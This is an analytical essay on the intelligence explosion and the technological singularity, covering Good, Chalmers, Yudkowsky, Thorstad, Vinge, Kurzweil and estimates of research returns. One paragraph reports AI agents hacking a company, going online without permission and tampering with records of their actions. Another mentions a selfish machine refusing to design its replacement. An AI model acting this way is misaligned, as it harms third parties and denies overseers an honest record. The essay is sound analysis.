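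Good left step 4 implicit. Step 3 is fairly safe. If people built the first such machine, and it designs machines better than people do, then it can design a machine better than any that people can build, and therefore better than itself.

Repeated self-improvement leads to an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too quickly, and that depends on how hard it is to build better minds. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which it does not. The first machine improves on itself by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never reaches 22%.

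In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers recalls a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. The teacher imagined a "superteacher", who had been taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. The obvious objection is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the human brain limits what any teaching can achieve. Anyone who rejects this argument but accepts Good's needs evidence that designing AI is different.

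Barrat, writing on Gizmodo, points out that people who quote the passage almost always omit the docility condition and the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Docility matters only for step 6, since a disobedient machine could also set off an explosion. But an explosion still requires a willing machine, and Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish one might not want to design a much better machine to replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

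Sixty years later, developers still cannot assume that their systems will be docile. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 of its internal AI agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned systems doing AI research could corrupt later systems.

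### Chalmers's version

Chalmers tried to state every premise, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which one was false. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI (within centuries).
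2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (within decades).
4. So there will be AI++.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Good's selfish machine would be one such defeater. Chalmers deliberately chose slow time frames. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

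Chalmers supported the step from AI to AI+ by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend to produce greater intelligence, since programs and learning algorithms usually have room for improvement. Biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, does not extend in this way.

The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers imagines a chain of systems, each designed by the last and more intelligent than it by at least some fixed margin. For the chain to continue, an increase in intelligence must always bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If it holds and each generation gains 10%, a hundred generations raise intelligence to almost 14,000 times its starting level. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++.

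He offered little evidence for the thesis. He wrote that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design, and contrasted Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this is one data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than him but could not have done what he did.

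Thorstad is right about the example. Chalmers also argued that smarter systems would keep finding new methods instead of refining a single old one. This is a better reason for optimism, but it is still not a measurement. By 2012 he thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

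Chalmers showed that the argument does not need to treat intelligence as a single quantity. It works if some ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and other abilities we care about rise with it. An explosion might therefore be uneven. He found such a rise more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked, in economic terms, how large a return an AI would get from investing its thinking in becoming a better thinker.

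He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Whether a chain reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. When k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and when it is above 1 the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut it down.

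The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The two cases have the same return on each round and differ only in generation time.

Yudkowsky wasn't claiming that AI behaves like uranium. He used k to sort the positions that people take.

| Return on reinvestment | Argument | Expected outcome |
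|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ("fizzle") | Most problems take exponentially more computing for each further gain, and easy discoveries soon run out | Self-improvement stalls, and AI is too expensive to replace most skilled workers |
| Slightly above 1 ("combustion") | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries, and has grown only about exponentially | Economic growth speeds up gradually, as AI takes on more of the work |
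| Far above 1, in short rounds ("explosion") | Evolution improved the brains of early humans without needing exponentially more time, and AI can redesign its own "brain", which people never could | One system improves itself enormously before it needs any new chip factories |

The fizzle can be very abrupt. Suppose the gain from thinking equals the natural logarithm of the units of thinking put in, so that 1,000 units produce a gain of 6.908. If the AI adds this gain to the original 1,000 units and tries again, it gets 6.915. Adding 6.915 to the original 1,000 instead gives 6.915 again, to three decimal places, so reinvestment has achieved almost nothing.

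Yudkowsky favoured the explosion, but admitted that his summary of human evolution was "incredibly oversimplified". His main proposal was that each side should write down its curve of returns precisely enough that historical evidence could refute it. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. This refutes the fizzle scenario's claim that AI is too expensive to use, but does not establish how large the return is.

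### Thorstad's objections

For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that growth in machine intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, so its defenders need strong evidence. He separates it from weaker claims about economic growth, which he thinks merit serious consideration.

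Thorstad's central objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problems and not from whoever is working on them.

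That is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI researchers would be exempt. But the loop also produces more researchers, so progress can accelerate even if each discovery takes more work than the last, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough. Thorstad's evidence doesn't compare that growth with the rate at which discoveries get harder.

Thorstad makes a related objection to Bostrom, who suggested that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant research effort. If so, computers must have been getting easier to improve, in the sense that the same effort kept producing larger absolute gains. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since chipmakers had to increase it about 18-fold to keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014.

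This defeats Bostrom's argument, but the same figures also weaken Thorstad's. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with roughly five doublings of transistors. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, Moore's law would have accelerated. Chips are not AI software, and five is too high a figure for labour alone because "effort" here includes spending on equipment as well as people. Even so, diminishing returns alone clearly don't rule out acceleration.

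Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth is unchanged, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Mining, building factories and generating power are all hard to speed up. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system works around obstacles, as a company does when it moves researchers onto a bottleneck, whereas uranium cannot push the control rod back out of a reactor. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which improvements in one area of research raise productivity in others. As Chan and colleagues summarise the result, automating software and hardware research fast enough could in principle produce an explosion even with bottlenecks. The objection is still open, because nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation. Even a tenfold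 speed-up would be a very large change, although it would fall short of the intelligence explosion that Thorstad set out to refute.

Physical limits will eventually matter. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and that pushing more power through them risks overheating. Defenders of the intelligence explosion agree that there is a limit but dispute how high it is. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution stopped near the upper limit of intelligence. The limits on chips are also weak evidence of how much the software running on them could improve.

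Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains on the usual measures. Whether the gains look linear depends partly on the choice of scale, as with the Elo points in the previous section.

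A more direct reply is that if better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the research force has doubled even if none of them is any more intelligent. But Ord points out that a model built on this idea describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and does not model the intelligence explosion itself. He sees it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive. Someone could therefore accept all of Thorstad's doubts about godlike machines and still expect AI research to speed up tenfold, but the reply does not show that this acceleration would produce Chalmers's AI++.

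### The returns ratio

Recent work has concentrated on whether research effort would grow faster than research gets harder. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and E is the effective amount of research labour, human or artificial. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed, and if λ is below 1, it less than doubles it because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then once the software is twice as good, the same research force improves it at half the percentage rate.

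If AI does all the research, better software means more AI researchers on the same chips, or more capable ones, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives the growth equation from the previous section, with a growth exponent p of 1 + λ − β. Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Over the long run, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. The figure of five for Moore's law was a ratio of this kind.

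The main estimates of r for AI come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI. They measured effort by the number of authors who had published in each, and progress by training efficiency, which is how little computing it takes to train a system to a given level of performance.

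The central estimates of r for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and all imply acceleration because they are above 1. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in the first two subfields the data are also compatible with progress that slows down.

Chan and colleagues took their estimates from Ho and Whitfill, averaging the central values to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so r = 1.39. The difference between the two exponents, 0.39, determines how fast progress accelerates. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

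The other rows of the table repeat the calculation with different values of λ, keeping β at 1.01.

| r | Each doubling takes | Fifth doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Software improvement needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% as long as the last | 10.4 months | never | – |
| 1 | as long as the last | 4.5 months | never | – |
| 1.2 | 87% as long | 2.6 months | 31 months | 90,000-fold |
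| 1.39 | 76% as long | 1.5 months | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.9 | 53% as long | 11 days | 9 months | 13-fold |

The last column shows why the height of the ceiling matters. For progress to become ten times as fast, software has to become 13 times as good if r is 1.9, but 90,000 times as good if r is 1.2. Nobody knows whether a 90,000-fold improvement is possible on a fixed stock of chips.

The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI takes over the research. That jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, so OpenAI's daily output is equivalent to the work of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of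 researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems.

### How far to trust the estimates

The central estimate of λ, 1.40, is suspiciously high. In the standard model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. One likely explanation is that AI companies were rapidly adding computing power over the same period, and some of the progress attributed to researchers came from the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when computing power is plentiful than when it is scarce. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that it would bias r upwards.

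The returns ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but even a correct estimate of r doesn't determine how quickly, because the speed also depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, β would be 0.72, and the difference would fall from 0.39 to 0.28. Progress would then take 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast, and software would have to improve about 3,900-fold along the way.

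Other errors could go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after an AI model's initial training, and better tools for it to use. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, but even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, more capable AI would add more to research than the growth model implies. Counting authors could bias the result in either direction. Economists have tested equations like this one on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the table.

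Davidson and colleagues model more than software progress. Their model includes spillovers between areas of research and lets higher economic output pay for more research. Growth could therefore still be explosive with a software ratio slightly below 1, if chips and investment also contributed. It would probably be slower than an explosion driven by software alone, because new chip factories take years to build.

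### Limited computing power and slow experiments

The calculation behind the table assumes that researchers are the only input, but they also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose that a useful experiment takes at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips could then run only a limited number of experiments, and a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Better algorithms wouldn't help, since they raise the effective computing power of the experiments and the largest runs by the same factor. Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) considers this possibility. Chan and colleagues take its limited data to imply that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest runs.

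It is unclear whether they have to grow. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and AI researchers might get better at it. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. This is probably the most important unknown in the dispute, because a need to grow could stop the acceleration even if Ho and Whitfill's estimates are correct.

Slow training is a separate problem, since the largest runs can take three months or more. In the central calculation, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about 16 days, so software would have to double nearly six times during a three-month run. Either each run would have to deliver several doublings, or most of the progress would have to come from quicker changes, such as repeatedly improving an already trained model. More efficient training could also shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear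 how far any of these approaches can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold progress back.

Training data could make an explosion uneven across fields, as Chalmers's version of the argument allows. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models have overcome this limit by making their own attempts and learning from which ones succeed. The same method partly works for AI research, because an agent can change code and measure the result. Biology often requires slow and expensive physical experiments, so AI might become superhuman at AI research well before it was superhuman at medicine.

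### An explosion can end

An intelligence explosion in this sense requires AI to be able to accelerate AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues take this condition from Tom Cunningham and colleagues' *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). It is stricter than requiring AI progress to speed up, which could happen simply because companies buy more chips and hire more people each year. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from AI had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

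Meeting the condition at one time doesn't guarantee that the explosion will last. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into physical and computational limits. Suppose that r stays at 1.39 for six doublings of software quality and then drops to 0.7 as the good ideas run out. The six doublings take about 15 months, by which time progress is five times as fast as at the start. After another 20 months, it has slowed to its original pace. The explosion has ended without anything becoming infinite, but software is more than 13,000 times as good as it was three years earlier, compared with about 200 times if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months.

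## The singularity as the point where prediction fails

Someone who knew that AI software would become 13,000 times as good in three years would still not know what people would do with it, or what it would do. Vinge wanted the word "singularity" to convey this kind of ignorance. In his sense, our ability to forecast breaks down, though the technology may improve along a smooth curve.

### What Vinge wrote in 1993

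In his NASA lecture, Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each change has to be tested in the real world. People can imagine the results of a change before making it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations even faster would take us into a world as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals. A visitor who had measured the pace of evolution for a billion years could not have used it to predict how quickly people would build cities. Our own models might fail for the same reason, since they describe a period when humans did all the thinking.

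That comparison is about speed, but Vinge didn't think speed was enough. He called a human-level mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Strong superhumanity would involve a different kind of thinking, which he admitted was hard to describe precisely.

Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That range ends in a few years. The lecture's better-known opening prediction, that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, reached its deadline in March 2023. Both forecasts are for the creation of superhuman intelligence. Vinge had no separate way to date the failure of prediction, and assumed that it would follow.

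News stories in 2026 often combine self-improving AI and its effects in a single definition of the singularity. A July 2026 IBTimes UK explainer defines it as the point where AI overtakes human intelligence and starts to improve itself too quickly for people to predict or control. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defines it as the point where people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, credits Good with the idea of the self-improving machine and Vinge with the idea that it makes the future unpredictable.

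These accounts simplify what Vinge wrote, but everything in them comes from him. He expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones, and at one point he called this "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity, having earlier said the same of superhumanity. But in his account the superhuman mind comes first and causes the runaway, and it need not be a machine. If a drug made a thousand people far more intelligent than anyone now alive, that would count as Vinge's Singularity even if no computer ever improved itself.

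The press definitions also fail to distinguish keeping up with change from predicting it. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. But some things can be predicted even when events move too fast to follow. For example, nobody can keep up with the trades on a stock exchange as they happen, but it is easy to predict that a share will have almost the same price on two exchanges at once.

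### Would you have to be as smart?

The main argument for a prediction horizon is that to know what a smarter agent will do, you would have to be at least as smart yourself. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as a proof by contradiction:

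1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof works only if "predict" means predicting every decision, in advance, by one's own thinking. A beginner can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, even a bad player can predict all its moves by running an exact copy first. But if the program is a dangerous superintelligence, running the copy is as dangerous as running the original.

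The proof also doesn't establish how often predictions will fail. Someone might correctly guess 90% of a stronger player's moves and still lose every game because of the other 10%. Being hard to predict isn't a sign of superior intelligence either. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital, a website about AI alignment, that an AI less competent than people overall could still surprise them just by searching among options they rarely consider.

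### Details, outcomes and probabilities

People who say that the future beyond superintelligence is unpredictable may mean any of three things, and chess helps to separate them.

| Claim about a superintelligence | The same claim about a chess program |
|---|---|
| Nobody can predict the details of what it will do | A weaker player cannot reliably name its next move |
| Nobody can predict the outcome | A weaker player cannot tell who will win |
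| Nobody can give useful probabilities for anything | A weaker player can do no better than a blind guess about moves or results |

In chess, the claim about details is true and the other two are false. Suppose a club player faces a program rated 800 Elo points higher and has a 50% chance of guessing each of its moves. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in a trillion. But the Elo formula gives the program an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or 99%, so the player can be almost certain of not winning. A wider gap makes the result easier to predict, even though the moves become harder to guess. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that Deep Blue's developers did not know which moves it would make but could predict that it would try to win.

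The world is harder to forecast than a chess game, partly because we may not know what a superintelligence wants. We may still be able to predict some of what it would do. The Arbital discussion gives the example of a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for, because efficient power is useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, made a bolder forecast of this sort, that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that its makers' values would largely determine what it did with the matter it reached, but that forecast depends on how well the makers can give it the values they intend.

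A superintelligence could use facts about physics or human psychology that nobody has discovered, so people would not recognise a plan that would work even if they saw it. Nobody in the 10th century could have worked out what people in the 20th century would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. But we know some limits on what is possible very well. For example, even an arbitrarily clever chemist should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals.

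So whether outcomes are predictable depends on how much we know about the system's goals and the laws it must work within. We can't determine this from its relative intelligence alone. A very clever system with a known goal might be easier to forecast, in the ways that matter most, than a mediocre one with an unknown goal.

The argument does not support the claim about probabilities. A chess beginner who has noticed that strong players usually open by advancing one of the two central pawns can predict their first move better than by guessing at random among the 20 legal ones. Yampolskiy says that his result does not rule out better-than-random prediction. He also proposes measuring unpredictability by how much an event changes the observer's beliefs, which assumes that the observer started with some probabilities.

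A defender of the stronger claim could reply that we can't assign probabilities to possibilities nobody has thought of, but we can give a probability to "something not on this list", or to a broad question such as whether there will be any humans in 2200. The answers might be poorly grounded and of little help in deciding what to do. That limitation is serious, but it is a matter of degree, unlike the "opaque wall across the future" that Vinge described in 1993.

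Vinge later moved back and forth between mild and strong versions of his claim. Replying to commentators in 1998, he noted that they most often criticised the strong version, that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas people in earlier conversations had most often doubted that human-level machines were possible. He still thought it very credible that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than past progress. His intuition also favoured the strong version, but he had no "killer argument" against the economist Robin Hanson, who held that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge had even come to find it plausible that a superhuman's conscious self might not be much deeper than a person's, and might simply have extraordinarily good intuition.

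Nine years later, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) returned to a strong version, in which events beyond the Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Given Hanson's point, the comparison is not very fair. While a flatworm cannot understand any explanation, a person can often follow a grandmaster's winning combination when someone explains it slowly afterwards, even if they could never have found it themselves.

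### The view from outside and from inside

How much an observer can predict also depends on the observer's position. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world, with ordinary humans watching from outside as the computers running it get faster.

At first, the outsiders can record events and study them in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment becomes too slow, and they can measure only coarse statistical properties, much as a physicist measures the temperature of a gas without following its molecules. The software minds would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Hutter doubts that the outsiders could still connect what they saw with intelligence.

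If the insiders' thoughts and virtual surroundings speed up together, they might notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. Suppose that after t outside years, their world runs at 10/(10 − t) times its original speed. By year 9 the insiders have lived through about 23 years, and by year 9.99 about 69. The total grows without limit as year 10 approaches, so the outsiders reach year 10 but the insiders never do. Hutter points out that this is the reverse of what happens with a black hole. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre after a finite time on her own watch, but to a distant observer she seems to slow down for ever and never cross the horizon.

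Prediction could therefore fail for outsiders but not for insiders. An insider might forecast the next year of her own life as well as we forecast ours, even if that year lasted only a second for outsiders. Hutter calls these scenarios caricatures, and a perfectly uniform speed-up is unlikely. But in three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, some people become part of the superhuman mind, so the world beyond his Singularity would be more opaque to some people than to others.

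Speed and intelligence also affect outsiders differently. If humans were already fairly close to the upper limit of intelligence, which Hutter thinks unlikely, outsiders could understand the recordings for as long as their technology let them make any. They would be like someone watching Vinge's weakly superhuman minds. Outsiders could also make some of the most important forecasts without understanding the insiders' thoughts. If the virtual society kept turning more matter into computers, Hutter expects that it would soon compete with the outsiders for resources and win.

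### A horizon that moves

In a 1997 mailing-list exchange, a correspondent defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, which he took to be Vinge's definition. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied that this made the singularity "observer-moment relative". Under that definition, even if technology accelerated immensely and machines improved themselves in ever shorter cycles, there would be no singularity for anyone who found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the result. He suggested calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the acceleration.

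According to The Week, Bostrom told Business Insider in 2026 that it may be impossible to know exactly when we enter the singularity. He compared entering it to gliding over a black hole's event horizon, which cuts people off from the rest of the universe without their noticing any change.

A black hole's event horizon is a good comparison for a point of no return, but it suits a prediction horizon less well because it is in the same place for every observer. A limit on foresight is more like the horizon at sea, which recedes as a ship sails towards it. *Re: The Singularity*, a 1998 post on the same mailing list, observes that people in 1798 could not have predicted 1898, and that people in 1898 could not have predicted 1998. If that were enough for a singularity, every recent century would have had one. The post answers that Vinge was worried about something worse, an inability to imagine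 the possibilities at all. That difference is real but one of degree, since hardly anyone in 1798 was imagining radio.

A moving horizon could still matter if it came close enough. Suppose that people can foresee a fixed amount of technological change, about as much as now takes 20 years. If the pace doubles, they can see 10 years ahead, and if it rises tenfold, they can see only two. If the pace grows exponentially, the distance shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so no particular date is the singularity. Only something like the finite-time singularity would bring the horizon to the present. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, describes a milder version of this shrinkage, in which people already talk about the near future in months instead of years. But that may show only that people have become more impatient.

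Magnus (2026), in *What the Singularity Actually Means*, a blog post that an AI assistant wrote from a human's outline, says that you can identify a prediction horizon only from its far side. This is nearly right. Forecasters can assign probabilities to events one, two and five years ahead, and score them as the dates arrive. If their one-year forecasts hold up but their five-year forecasts are no better than chance, their horizon was somewhere in between. Scoring the forecasts takes up to five years, and the result depends on the questions, because some events, such as eclipses, will stay easy to predict whatever happens to AI. A date for the horizon therefore means little unless it specifies a group of forecasters, a type of question and a standard of accuracy.

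The same test applies to the claim that we have already reached the horizon. If we have, forecasts for next year are almost worthless, which is easy to check a year later. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus considers this meaning of the word among others, and thinks we can still predict what comes next.

### Forecasts about life beyond it

If the singularity is defined as the point beyond which nobody can predict anything, then every forecast about life after it contradicts the definition. In July 2026 Altman said that we were now in the singularity and, IBTimes UK reports, predicted that it would be hugely positive for the world. He had no grounds for predicting this if he meant that strong prediction horizon, but his remarks are consistent if he meant an intelligence explosion, though the prediction could still be wrong.

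The mild version of the horizon allows such forecasts but gives a reason to treat them as tentative. Vinge made many himself. In the 1993 lecture, he described human extinction as one possibility and a world of immortal minds that copy and merge parts of themselves as another. He also thought people could still influence the result. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which something small can set off, and wrote that we have the freedom to "establish initial conditions". That freedom would be useless if we had no idea which conditions lead to better results. In 1998 he said speculating about superhumans was fun, and also a matter of life and death if the takeoff was soft.

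The builders of a superintelligence would have to make forecasts of this kind whether or not they believed in a horizon. Yampolskiy quotes a statement of what Arbital calls Vinge's Principle, which holds that an agent designing another agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the other will do. Deep Blue's programmers could do this because the rules of chess define winning, and they could check over thousands of games that the program's moves were aimed at winning. The builders of a superintelligence would have no such rules to define success, and they would need to know the system's goal before it was powerful enough for that goal to matter.

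## The singularity as a long acceleration

Good and Vinge expected history to change course when a superhuman mind appeared. Kurzweil expects such minds too, but sees them as the next stage of an acceleration that began with the first living cells. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so quickly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly.

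### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that any evolutionary process speeds up, because each stage provides better methods for creating the next. The first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands to evolve. Technology continues the process at a faster pace, since people use their best tools to make better ones. Progress also speeds up because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

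In his 2001 essay on the law, Kurzweil describes the progress of every particular technology as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. He argues that another technology then takes over, so overall growth continues. His main evidence is the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers, which used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

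That forecast has held up in part. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of a book critical of Silicon Valley's hopes for the future, Adam Becker quotes Tsu-Jae King Liu, a co-inventor of the current leading transistor design. Manufacturers are now stacking transistors vertically, and Liu expects the number on a chip to keep growing exponentially until the end of the decade. But the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations. This is a problem for Kurzweil, whose preferred measure is speed per dollar, although better chip designs can raise that even when transistors get no cheaper.

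Kurzweil got his two famous dates, 2029 and 2045, by extending the computing trend. He estimated that simulating the functions of a human brain would take about 10^16 calculations per second, which $1,000 would buy by around 2023. Brain scans would reveal how to write the software, and by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. By 2045, in a passage Becker quotes, people would "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they had created. In Good's version, by contrast, the machines leave people behind. Kurzweil told Science Friday in 2024 that he was keeping both dates, though AI would probably pass the test sooner.

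AI companies have made a lot of progress without copying the brain, but this weakens the forecast less than it might seem. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) described copying the brain as something like an existence proof, a way to show that people could find the software somehow.

He also estimated that the overall pace of technological change doubles every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. His figure is roughly right if each decade is counted at the pace it reaches by its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the pace grows continuously, the total is about 15,000 years.

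Kurzweil added that the first 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years and the next 20 only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, reads this as the start of an endless series and argues that it soon becomes absurd. If each step took half as long as the last, the whole series would end by 2028. Kurzweil's rounded figures therefore suggest a finite-time singularity, but his rule that the pace doubles every decade doesn't produce one. It gives steps of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which shrink too slowly for their total to be finite.

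### Why Kurzweil's singularity is finite

Kurzweil put his two loops into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book. If better computers help people learn how to build computers, and this knowledge makes computers better, both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The result is a double exponential, which is super-exponential but finite on every date. Kurzweil fitted one to the 20th-century machines:

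calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Doubling time on this curve | Growth over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 4.1 years | 6-fold |
| 1950 | 2.2 years | 28-fold |
| 2000 | 1.2 years | 450-fold |
| 2045 | 8 months | 40,000-fold |

The doubling time halves about every 57 years, not with every doubling as it does on a hyperbola.

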